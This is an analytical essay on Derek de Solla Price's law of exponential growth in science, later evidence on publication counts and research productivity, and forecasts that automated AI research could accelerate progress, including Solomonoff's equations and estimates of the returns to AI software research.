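# Derek de Solla Price's exponential growth of science and forecasts of automated research

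## How Price measured the growth of science and why he expected it to slow

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price set out his growth law between 1951 and 1965. He found that science had doubled in size about every 10 to 15 years for some three centuries by the 1960s, measuring size by the number of papers, journals or researchers, regardless of quality. He also argued that this growth had to slow, because a society has only so many people and so much money to give to research. Forecasts of automated research, in which AI systems do most of the work that human researchers did, have reopened the question of whether growth must slow, since machines might remove the limit on people or might only add papers.

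Price (1922–1983) was an English-American physicist who became a historian of science at Yale. Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, in their foreword to the 1986 edition of his best-known book, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, call him the father of scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. They also remark that he liked to call "laws" what others would have called hypotheses.

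According to Keats (2019) in *Discover*, Price first noticed the exponential growth of science in the late 1940s, when he was teaching mathematics in Singapore. He was keeping a set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in his bedroom while a new library was built. He stacked the volumes by decade, starting from 1665, and saw that the heights of the stacks rose exponentially.

### Exponential growth and how to plot it

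A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a fixed proportion of its current size each year. If it starts at N₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, its size after t years is N₀ × e^(gt), and its doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by g. A doubling time of 15 years means compound growth of 4.7 percent a year, and one of 10 years means 7.2 percent. Over a century, the slower rate multiplies a quantity by about 100 and the faster rate by about 1,000.

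On ordinary graph paper, an exponential curve looks nearly flat and then rises steeply. It has this shape whatever year the graph ends, so every generation seems to live at the start of an explosion. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much paper as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line with no apparent takeoff, and a bend in the line means that the growth rate has changed.

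Price usually plotted cumulative totals, counting everything that had appeared since some starting date, because a running total smooths out year-to-year variation. While growth is steady, the total and the yearly output have the same doubling time, and the total equals the yearly output divided by the growth rate g. With a doubling time of 11 years, the total is about 16 times the current year's output, which is why Price could remark that the whole past literature of a field amounted to some sixteen years' work at the current pace.

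When the growth rate changes, yearly output and the running total no longer grow in step. If yearly output levels off, the running total keeps rising in a straight line, and it can never fall. As Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* points out, Price's graph of journals since 1665 shows all the journals founded by each date, including those that had closed. Garfield (1991), in *In Truth, The 'Flood' Of Scientific Literature Is Only A Myth*, quotes Price's 1963 figures of about 50,000 periodicals founded, of which 30,000 were still being published.

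### Two bibliographies

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, measured the growth of two bodies of literature whose boundaries others had already carefully defined. The broader one was *Physics Abstracts*, a journal of summaries covering all of physics, which he counted from 1900 on. Between 1920 and 1937, its running total followed an exponential curve very closely. The world wars disturbed the curve, and Price judged that they prevented more physics papers than they produced by stimulating research.

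His other case was the narrow field of determinants and matrices. He used Thomas Muir's history for the years to 1919, two abstracting journals for the 1930s and 1940s, and a guess for the 1920s. A few papers date from before 1760, but from that year the total grew as if it had started from a single paper, doubling every 11.8 years until 1880. His equation, e^(n/17) with n counted in years from 1760, gives a little over 1,100 papers by then. After 1880 growth became linear, and the number of new papers each year stayed at roughly the 1880 rate, about 70 by his equation.

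Price considered whether the later bibliographies had missed more and more papers, but thought this unlikely to explain so long a stretch. (The bend also falls well inside the period that Muir alone covered, so the change of source cannot have caused it.) He preferred an explanation that compared research to geographical exploration. In unknown territory, each discovery stimulates others, and a field attracts new workers in proportion to the activity already there. When the research front moves past a field, recruitment stops, a constant number of workers stays to consolidate it, and output becomes constant too. He allowed that the problem might be partly an artifact of imposing boundaries on a body of knowledge that has none.

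Price was more careful in 1951 than his later reputation suggests. He wrote that making such a measurement was easier than knowing what one had measured. He counted all papers equally, although some were obviously far more important, and defended the count only as an index of activity, provided that the mix of good and bad papers stayed the same over the period. He thought it had in his two cases, but had grave doubts about earlier dates. He also warned against generalizing from two examples, though he reported similar curves for British patents and the membership of learned societies. Sudden advances by outstanding individuals left no visible mark on the curve. That regularity made forecasting possible, but it also means that the count shows almost nothing of the events most people have in mind when they speak of scientific progress.

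### The general law

Ten years later, Price dropped this caution and announced a "law of exponential increase" in *Science Since Babylon* (1961). Under this law, quoted in Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013), each advance generates new advances at a reasonably constant birth rate. According to the passages in The Portal Wiki's *Science Since Babylon*, the number of journals doubled about every 15 years, which meant growth by a factor of ten in fifty years, a thousand in a century and a half, and a million in the three hundred years since the mid-seventeenth century.

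*Little Science, Big Science* (1963) widened the earlier estimate to the range that people usually quote. Counts that apply only a minimal definition of science double in 10 years, while more selective counts of papers and authors double in 15. The economist Robin Hanson copied out the key passage in a mailing-list post, *Re: Why growth may stay slow* (Hanson, 1998).

In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years and a total growth factor of a little under a million over three centuries. Only the 15-year doubling time fits that total. Three hundred years contain twenty 15-year doublings, which multiply to 2²⁰, or just over a million. Doubling every 10 years would instead give thirty doublings and a factor of 2³⁰, or over a billion.

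Even the factor of a million comes from extending the growth rate backward rather than from a count. Growing from one journal to fifty thousand takes 15.6 doublings, or 234 years at 15 years each, which puts the effective start near 1730. Hanson describes the graph in the 1963 book as showing 15-year doublings from about that date. In part 2 of *The Chicago lectures*, a talk broadcast in September 1965, Price counted from about 1700 and claimed a factor of only about 100,000. The law still holds, but it describes some 230 to 260 years of journals, after an earlier period when journals were few and their growth was irregular.

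Price's 1963 book opens with the best-known consequence of this growth, that "80 to 90 percent of all the scientists that have ever lived" were alive when he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). The share follows from the doubling time. If the number of scientists who have ever worked doubles every 15 years, it doubles three times during a 45-year career, from N to 8N. Seven of every eight scientists in history therefore entered the profession during that career, and if most of them are still living, about 87.5 percent of all scientists are alive. A span of 35 years gives 80 percent and one of 50 years gives 90 percent, which matches Price's range.

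An observer in 1800 or 1900 would have calculated the same 7/8 if science had been growing at the same rate, so the figure is no sign that the present is special. It depends on how fast science grows and would fall if growth slowed.

In 1961, Price estimated that science in the United States doubled every ten years, while nonscientific things took about thirty. In each thirty-year generation, science therefore grew eightfold and everything else doubled, so the density of science in the culture quadrupled.

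### Whether papers breed papers

Until 1965, the law of exponential growth was a curve fitted to counts. That year Price tried to derive it from the rate at which existing papers lead to new ones. He found that the average paper is cited about once a year after publication and that a new paper cites about 12 earlier ones. Every 100 existing papers therefore receive about 100 citations a year, enough for about eight new papers (100/12). At that rate the literature grows by about 8 percent a year and doubles in roughly nine years, slightly faster than the law predicts.

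Arithmetically, this restates the growth rate. Every reference in one paper is a citation to another. Suppose a literature of N papers grows by a fraction g each year and each new paper contains R references. The gN new papers then contain gRN citations, an average of gR for each existing paper. The citation rate must equal gR whatever causes the growth, so dividing it by R only returns g. In *Networks of Scientific Papers*, published in *Science* the same year, Price did the calculation in reverse. In the passage that newsfan (2007) quotes in *a marker is put*, he started from growth of about 7 percent a year, or seven new papers for every hundred old ones. With some 15 references in each new paper, he arrived at about one citation per old paper per year.

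The identity explains growth only if there is a separate reason why the citation rate stays at one a year however large the literature gets. Linear growth satisfies the same identity, with the rate falling as papers accumulate. If authors wrote longer reference lists, the citation rate would rise, but they would have no reason to write fewer papers. Price's underlying idea, that results suggest further problems to work on, is a causal hypothesis and may well be right, but the citation figures do not test it.

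The world wars provide something closer to a test of whether existing papers set the pace for new ones. Price had plotted the citations made in 1961 by the publication year of the cited papers, and the plot dips to about half the normal level in each war. If existing papers do set the pace, the papers that went unwritten during the wars should have left output permanently lower, by roughly a tenth after each war. Griffith (1988), in *Derek Price's Puzzles*, found that the points return to the level they would have reached without a war, but could not explain why. A gap of a tenth could go unnoticed in a line drawn by eye. Still, the recovery fits better with a pace set by something outside the literature, such as the number of posts and students. Griffith also doubted Price's belief that old papers stop aging. He estimated that their use falls by about 1 percent a year even after allowing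 for growth.

### Size and quality

Price distinguished growth in the number of scientists from scientific progress. In the passage that Hanson copied, Price gives a longer doubling time, about 20 years, for work of very high quality. The June 1963 review of *Little Science, Big Science* in The New York Review of Books reports a related rule that the number of good scientists increases only as the square root of the number of all scientists. The two statements agree if the number of all scientists doubles every 10 years, because the square root of an exponentially growing quantity takes twice as long to double. If the number of all scientists doubles every 15 years, the number of good scientists would take 30 years to double.

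The square root comes from the lopsided way in which scientists publish. About half of the papers in a field, by Price's estimate, come from a core of authors no larger than the square root of the total. In a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand would write half of the literature and perhaps 70 to 80 percent of what is important in it. (This rule about authors is what people often call "Price's law", and it is separate from the growth law.)

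Price held that research spending rises as the square of the number of scientists, since a country must offer better salaries and equipment to attract more of them from a limited supply of talent. Combined with the rule that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total, this means that tripling the good scientists takes nine times as many scientists in all and 81 times the spending. American research spending was then about 2 percent of gross national product by the reviewer's round figure, and 81 times that is 1.6 times the whole national product. Price's figure of "more than double" the national product requires a starting share nearer 2.5 percent.

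However, the figure of 81 is three to the fourth power, and small changes in the two rules alter it greatly. If good scientists increased as the 0.6 power of the total and cost as the 1.5 power, tripling them would multiply the cost by about 16. The cost rule also rested on a short period, because Price saw the steep rise only after the Second World War. Before then, research had taken a steady share of national income. Price's conclusion that cost rises faster than the number of good scientists is more secure than his estimate of how much faster.

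In 1965 Price went further and conjectured that the logarithm of a field's head count might be the better measure of its stature. It seemed to him about as hard for an author to go from 100 papers to 200 as from one to two. On that view, when papers and people grow exponentially, stature grows only linearly. This is much slower than growth under the square root, where good science still grows exponentially. Price offered the idea as an analogy with experimental psychology, where a sensation grows by equal steps as the stimulus grows by equal ratios. Economists later studied a related gap as research productivity, the growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the research effort that produced it.

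### The ceiling

Growth in a finite world, such as that of fruit flies in a bottle, tends to follow a logistic curve, an S-shape that begins as an exponential and levels off at a ceiling, K. The yearly increase is gN(1 − N/K) instead of gN. While N is a small fraction of K, the term in brackets is close to one and the curve looks exponential. The yearly increase peaks when N reaches half of K, by which point the percentage growth rate has halved, and then shrinks toward zero.

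The early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about the height of the ceiling. Two and a half centuries of steady exponential growth are equally good evidence for a ceiling ten times higher and for one a thousand times higher. Price therefore based his ceiling on the supply of people and money. Science had grown by five orders of magnitude, he wrote in 1963, and could not grow by another two, or there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" and a research bill of twice all the money available. Scientific workers already made up about 2 percent of the labor force and research about 2 percent of national product, so a hundredfold increase would bring both to 200 percent. At a factor of ten every fifty years, that would take about a century. This is a sound argument that growth at the old rate must end, but it gives little indication of when, since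 growth could start to slow when scientists made up 5 percent of the labor force or 30 percent.

Price thought the slowdown had already begun. He was tentative in the book, where Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes him wondering whether the past 250 years had been "a sort of adolescent stage" before science reached adult size. By 1965 he was writing that manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen increasingly short of the old growth rate since about 1950, though postwar recovery had hidden this at first. He reasoned that growth takes about three doubling times to go from free to saturated, whatever the ceiling, so he expected virtual breakdown between 1980 and 1995, 30 to 45 years after 1950.

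It is correct that the length of the slowdown does not depend on the ceiling, because only the ratio N/K affects the timing. The figure of three doubling times depends on where one marks the beginning and end of the slowdown. A logistic curve takes three doubling times to rise from about 26 to 74 percent of its ceiling, but more than six to rise from 10 to 90 percent. By the wider definition, a slowdown that began in 1950 would last 63 to 95 years.

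Price did not expect science worldwide to slow at the same time as science in the "over-developed countries." Developing countries were at the start of their own growth curves, and he supposed that their growth would keep world science doubling at its usual rate while the over-developed countries stagnated and no single nation held a majority of science any longer. World science would still reach a limit later, because developing countries also have finite populations.

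Price also allowed that growth might not simply level off. A curve nearing its ceiling may swing up and down, as the output of some minerals has done, or conditions may change so much that a new S-curve starts with the old ceiling as its floor. He called this second possibility escalation and gave the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages as an example. The reviewer in 1963 found the crisis convincing but was less convinced by the hopes of getting past it. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020*, call the predicted plateau "ultimately incorrect". Escalation makes that verdict harder to interpret, because growth beyond the expected ceiling could mean that Price had put the ceiling too low or that a new curve had begun, and a head count alone can't show which happened.

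## After 1963: the growth of papers and the debate over research productivity

Price expected the growth of science in the richest countries to break down between 1980 and 1995. David Goodstein, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, thought it had stopped earlier. In *The Big Crunch* (1994), he extended the straight line in Price's graph of journals to 2000, where it reached a million, but the world then had about 40,000.

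This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because Price's line counts every journal ever founded, while the 40,000 were journals still being published. By Price's figures, about 30,000 journals were still being published in 1963. If that number had doubled every 15 years, it would have reached about 125,000 by 1994, so the actual count of 40,000 fell short by a factor of three, not twenty-five. Even so, growth from 30,000 to 40,000 in 31 years is less than 1 percent a year.

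Goodstein also plotted the number of physics doctorates that American universities awarded each year. It rose from about 10 in 1900 to 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. The same trend would have produced 10,000 a year by the 1990s, but the number stayed near 1,000 after 1970. This plateau resembles a logistic curve near its ceiling. But Price had seen the same pattern in the literature on determinants and matrices, whose yearly output leveled off after 1880 while science as a whole kept growing, so a plateau in one field in one country is weak evidence about other fields or countries.

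### What the paper counts show

Goodstein believed that nearly every other measure agreed with his two. The number of papers does not. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, fitted growth curves to the running totals of publications in four databases (Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic). The longest series starts in 1670, and all four end in 2018. A single exponential curve gives growth of 4.10 percent a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years, slightly slower than Price's range. Curves that allow the growth rate to change fit much better, and they divide the history into four main periods:

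| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

A fifth segment, for the Second World War, barely improves the fit. The worldwide literature has grown faster since around 1950, when Price thought the slowdown had begun, than it did in the seventy years before.

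Bornmann and colleagues also tried a logistic curve, or S-curve, and rejected it because a plain exponential fitted the whole literature better. In the physical and technical sciences alone, the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the exponential, though both fitted far worse than a curve with several segments. Bornmann and colleagues fitted only a single S-curve to the entire period and dismissed a chain of S-curves as implausible without fitting one, so they did not test what Price called escalation, in which a new curve starts from the old ceiling.

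The newest count gives a similar growth rate. *Drivers of Article Growth*, by Elsevier and Jisc, which runs digital services for British universities, uses Elsevier's Scopus database and finds that yearly output rose from about 500,000 articles in 1975 to over four million in 2025. An eightfold rise in fifty years is a doubling every 16.7 years, or growth of 4.2 percent a year. In announcing the study, Jisc (2026) gave a growth rate of 5.1 percent next to the fifty-year figure, but that rate is the average for the past decade only. At 5.1 percent a year, output would have grown twelvefold over the fifty years.

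Counts of papers differ widely between databases. Reviewer3's *The Acceleration of Scientific Publishing* (2026), an analysis by a software vendor, counts 7.2 million articles for 2025 in the open database OpenAlex, against the four million in Scopus. For 2022 it counts 5.7 million, while an earlier, more selective count found 2.8 million. Yet between 2016 and 2022 the first count grew by 48 percent and the second by 47 percent. Coverage seems to affect the total much more than the growth rate, at least over a few years. Over centuries it could distort the growth rate more, because a database may be missing a larger share of old papers than of new ones, which would make growth look too fast.

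Much of the disagreement with Goodstein therefore comes from what each side counted. The number of papers kept growing while the number of journals hardly did, so the average journal must have come to publish many more papers, and the number of journals stopped being a good measure of the size of science.

Price's forecast about countries has held up better than his dates. Jisc and Elsevier report that low- and middle-income countries, including China and India, produced 11 percent of the world's articles in 1995 and 54 percent in 2025. If world output grew by 4.2 percent a year throughout, output grew by about 1.9 percent a year in high-income countries, doubling every 36 years, and by nearly 10 percent a year in the others. Some of the growth in the others may reflect Scopus adding more of their journals. Still, this is roughly the pattern Price described, with slower growth in the old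 scientific powers and newcomers keeping the world total on course. He was wrong about a breakdown by 1995, but that doesn't refute his argument that science can't outgrow the supply of people forever.

The number of papers seems to have grown mostly because there are more researchers, not because each one publishes more. Jisc says that article numbers closely track research spending and the number of researchers. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of over 40,000 scientists which found that individual publication rates, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen in a century. Paper counts therefore mostly reflect how many researchers are working and do not measure how much they discover.

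### Rescher's logarithm

Price had put the doubling time of very good work at about 20 years. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher was more pessimistic in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He sorted results into grades of importance and proposed that each grade grows more slowly than the one below it. In his scheme, important results grow as the square root of the total volume of work ever done, much as in Price's rule for good scientists, and first-rate results grow only as the logarithm of that volume.

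Under a logarithmic law, every doubling of Q adds the same number of first-rate results. If science doubles every 15 years, each 15-year period yields as many first-rate results as the last, but requires as much work as was done in all previous history. If yearly effort stopped growing, each doubling of Q would take about twice as long as the one before, and first-rate results would become steadily rarer. Exponential growth, which Price thought had to end, would therefore be just enough to keep the rate of discovery constant.

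This law is hard to test because someone has to decide which results are first-rate. A historian who tends to pick about ten great discoveries for every decade will confirm the law regardless of what was actually discovered.

### Research productivity

Economists can avoid that judgment by measuring the effect of research on something quantifiable, such as crop yields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) do this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by calculating research productivity, or growth per unit of research effort. They measure effort by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, with less talented researchers counting for less because they earn less.

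Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues test this assumption for the United States using total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 while TFP growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1 percent a year. At that rate it halves roughly every 13 years, so research effort must double that often to keep growth steady.

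An economy might also grow by inventing new kinds of products. The extra researchers could then be spreading over more products, with research on each one as productive as ever. To check this, Bloom and colleagues examined individual technologies.

Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a continuously compounded rate of 35 percent a year. To keep up that pace, the industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. That factor falls to 8 if one counts only the share of each firm's research spending that its patents link to semiconductors, and rises to 26 under a broader definition.

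In farming, Bloom and colleagues compared the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with spending on breeding and crop protection, and found that research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. In medicine, they divided the years of life saved from a disease by the number of publications about it, or by the number reporting clinical trials.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
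|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| All cancers, by publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All cancers, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Heart disease, by publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

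The medical results are the weakest. Productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, and the size of the overall decline depends heavily on which publications one counts. Effort is measured here by the number of papers, which raises Price's old problem again. If researchers had started spreading the same work over more papers, measured productivity would have fallen even if medicine had achieved just as much.

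Bloom and colleagues also studied companies listed on US stock markets. Among the 469 firms they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12 percent of these firms.

### Thirteen years and Price's 10 to 15

The 13-year figure falls within Price's range, but the match proves little. Price measured how fast the world's papers and scientists multiplied, mostly before 1960. The 13-year figure is the doubling time that American research spending, converted into researchers, would have needed since the 1930s to prevent any slowdown. The actual doubling time was about 16 years.

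The figure also largely results from that growth. TFP growth changed fairly little, so dividing it by an effort that doubles every 16 years gives a ratio that halves at a similar pace, whatever made the effort grow. Had effort grown half as fast with the same economic results, the same calculation would have given a halving time of more than 20 years.

To separate the growth of effort from the difficulty of research, Bloom and colleagues use an equation that, apart from a constant, reads

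growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of the technology and S is research effort. The exponent β shows how much harder it becomes to achieve a further percentage gain as the technology improves. The exponent λ is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues mostly set λ to one, partly because the wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits. A lower value makes the decline smaller without removing it.

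If λ is one, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows. For chips, that is 6.8 percent divided by 35 percent, or about 0.2. For the US economy, where TFP grew by well under 2 percent a year, it is about 3.1. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy, but only because chips advanced faster. Each doubling of chip density made the next about 15 percent harder (2^0.2), while each doubling of TFP made the next more than eight times as hard (2^3.1).

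The equation also gives the returns to research (r), the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When λ is one, A eventually becomes proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so r is 1/β, or about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. Rescher's law has the same form if each first-rate result improves the technology by a fixed percentage.

*Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that growth can continue even as ideas get harder to find. In the equation, growth stays constant as long as S grows at β/λ times the growth rate of A. Price's ceiling matters here because once the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population, say 1 percent a year, a β of 3.1 allows long-run TFP growth of only about 0.3 percent.

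Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises output over many years and partly depreciates. A delay alone would not remove the trend, because when research effort grows steadily, effort twenty years earlier was growing at the same rate. Depreciation is a better objection, particularly in farming, where some research only stops pests and diseases from reducing yields. That work is useful even when yields don't rise. But if higher yields require more of it, raising them further has become harder.

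### Equal steps or equal percentages

In a comment on the working paper, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the measure. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. The choice of measure can reverse the result. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. Measured by transistors added per researcher, chip research became more than 100,000 times as productive.

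Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage, and that this amount increased only in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. If so, the percentage growth rate falls between those increases because the same amount is added to a larger total. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, set American TFP at 1 in 1947 and add 0.025 a year. Growth then starts at 2.5 percent, falls to 1.25 percent after forty years, when TFP has doubled, and reaches 1 percent after sixty, close to what happened.

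They tested the idea on US data from 1890 to 2022, using an additive and an exponential model to forecast total factor productivity ten years ahead from successive dates. The data up to 1960 did not clearly favor either model, but by the end of the period the evidence strongly favored the additive one. The additive model also forecast better in most of 23 countries, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30 to 60 percent larger.

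A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* had already pointed to a critique of Philippon's earlier paper. The critique found that exponentials do better over longer periods, and that the additive model's recent success has more to do with how each model treats random errors. This objection still partly applies to the 2026 test, which gives the additive model shocks of constant size and the exponential model shocks that scale with TFP. It is less able to explain the larger ten-year errors, because they concern the forecasts themselves. The length of the record may matter more. In the additive model's own estimates, the yearly step more than tripled between about 1930 and 1950. If the step grows only at rare intervals, TFP looks linear within each interval and more like an exponential across several.

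Even if TFP is additive, most of the decline in research productivity remains. If the steps have stayed equal since the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, each researcher contributes only a twenty-third as much to a step. Jones and colleagues infer a β of about 1 for the whole economy, but if λ is also 1, 23 times the effort should have produced steps 23 times as large. Their estimate works only if extra researchers mostly duplicated one another's work or if effort grew much less than the spending figures suggest. They regard the measurement of research effort as a critical issue, because formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovation and the data are usually missing before the Second World War. They base their test on TFP alone. Medicine is also a problem for the additive view, because research productivity fell there even when measured in years of life saved, which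 is already an additive measure.

### Whether papers have become less disruptive

Another way to judge research quality is by how later papers cite it. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk did this for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their disruption index scores a paper close to 1 if later work cites it but not its references, which means it has displaced what came before, and close to −1 if later work also cites the references, which means it has built on them. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers, however, stayed about the same from year to year, as Rescher's law would predict for first-rate results in a literature that grows exponentially.

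Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that gaps in the data had created the trend. A paper with no references listed in the database automatically scores 1, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references. Such gaps are more common in older records, which inflates the early averages. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant when these papers are excluded, even in their critics' data.

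Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a different problem, the growth of the literature. As reference lists get longer, a later paper becomes more likely to cite one of an earlier paper's references for unrelated reasons, which lowers the earlier paper's score even if research has not changed. Excluding papers without references does not correct this. Park and colleagues may well be right that some decline is real, but the fall of more than 90 percent is not a reliable measure of its size.

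## Forecasts that automated researchers will speed up progress

Price expected the supply of people and money to limit the growth of science. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a scientist, but once a program can do a scientist's work, its owner can add another copy for the cost of the computer that runs it. The supply of people would then no longer limit growth. Money still would, though less so as computers became cheaper.

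### Lem's artificial scientists and Solomonoff's infinity

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem connected Price's growth curve to automated research in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book about the long-term future of technology. Citing Price's *Science Since Babylon*, he repeated the 15-year doubling time for journals and expected growth to slow within 30 to 70 years because science would run out of people to recruit. He called the crisis a "megabyte bomb" because information would keep arriving with no new scientists to absorb it. Lem thought machines could reinforce the scientists, but an "army of artificial scientists" would only postpone the crisis, since their number could not grow forever either. He thought overcoming it would require a different structure of science, perhaps one built around machines far more intelligent than people.

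Lem also wrote that the number of scientists doubled every ten years, but the number of discoveries doubled only every thirty. At those rates, doubling the number of discoveries took eight times as many scientists.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, turned the idea into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that machines had reached human ability in computer science and that someone spent a steady sum each year on buying more of them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

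dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

R is the yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The constant k is ln 2 divided by 4, because computing power per dollar was then doubling about every four years. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = R + k(c² − 1)/2. The squared term appears because a larger community makes computers cheaper faster, and each dollar then adds more to the community. This term makes c infinite after about 4½ years for R = 1, 11 years for R = 0.1 and 21½ years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold adds only 17 years.

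Solomonoff's scenario used the middle case. He guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them would cost $100 billion. After forty years, that cost would fall to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1.

In the model, a fixed number of researchers can keep doubling computing power every four years forever, so research never gets harder. Bloom and colleagues later found that chip research does get harder. Solomonoff himself took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, most likely because computing costs stop falling. He instead estimated that the community would be at least 100 times larger after the eleven years.

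### When growth feeds on itself

The research-productivity equation makes the growth rate of a technology A proportional to S^λ × A^(−β), where S is research effort. The A^(−β) term, which Solomonoff left out, means that research gets harder as A rises. Population and budgets determine S when researchers are human, but S can depend on A itself when research is automated. The simplest assumption is that S grows in proportion to A, so that a technology twice as good supports twice as many automated researchers.

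Substituting A for S makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, A keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes a year |
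|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (US economy, β = 3.1) | 4.3 times | 338 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 7½ months |
| 5 (computer chips, β = 0.2) | 0.57 times | 6 weeks |

For r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and all the doubling times add up to about nine times the first. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many would fit into a little over nine years. The infinity that Solomonoff found therefore still occurs with moderate diminishing returns, but not when r is 1 or less.

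The chip and economy figures lead to opposite conclusions, although research effort grew at broadly similar rates in both. The return on that effort differed, partly because total factor productivity is an average over many activities that improve slowly. Lem's doubling times would give an r of one third, close to the economy's figure, if A were measured by the number of discoveries.

Neither value is enough to predict the effect of automated research. A three-million-fold increase in transistors per chip did not produce three million times as much research, so S did not grow in proportion to A. The economy's figure may be too pessimistic, because if machines could also build more machines, the number of automated researchers could grow even without better technology.

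### Returns to research on AI software

The feedback could be fastest in software, because existing computers can run more copies of a more efficient program. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. By "explosion" they mean that progress keeps accelerating.

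They illustrate it with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though more and more papers appear. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and if each later doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the number of researchers becomes infinite after eight months. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to know how many papers each doubling took as well as how many were written, which is Price's distinction between size and quality again.

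One can estimate r for real software by comparing how fast programs became more efficient with how fast the research effort grew. Forethought relies mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field, Epoch put r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

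Forethought then adjusts these figures. Training efficiency leaves out improvements made after training, such as better prompting, and counting them might double r. Counting new abilities might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stay fixed. If r is 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it would take 0.71 times as long. The adjustments are judgments and are as large as the measured values, so the range leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

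Progress could still be very fast for a year if r were below 1. If full automation cut the first doubling to one month and r were 0.7, there would be five doublings within ten months, a gain of about 30-fold.

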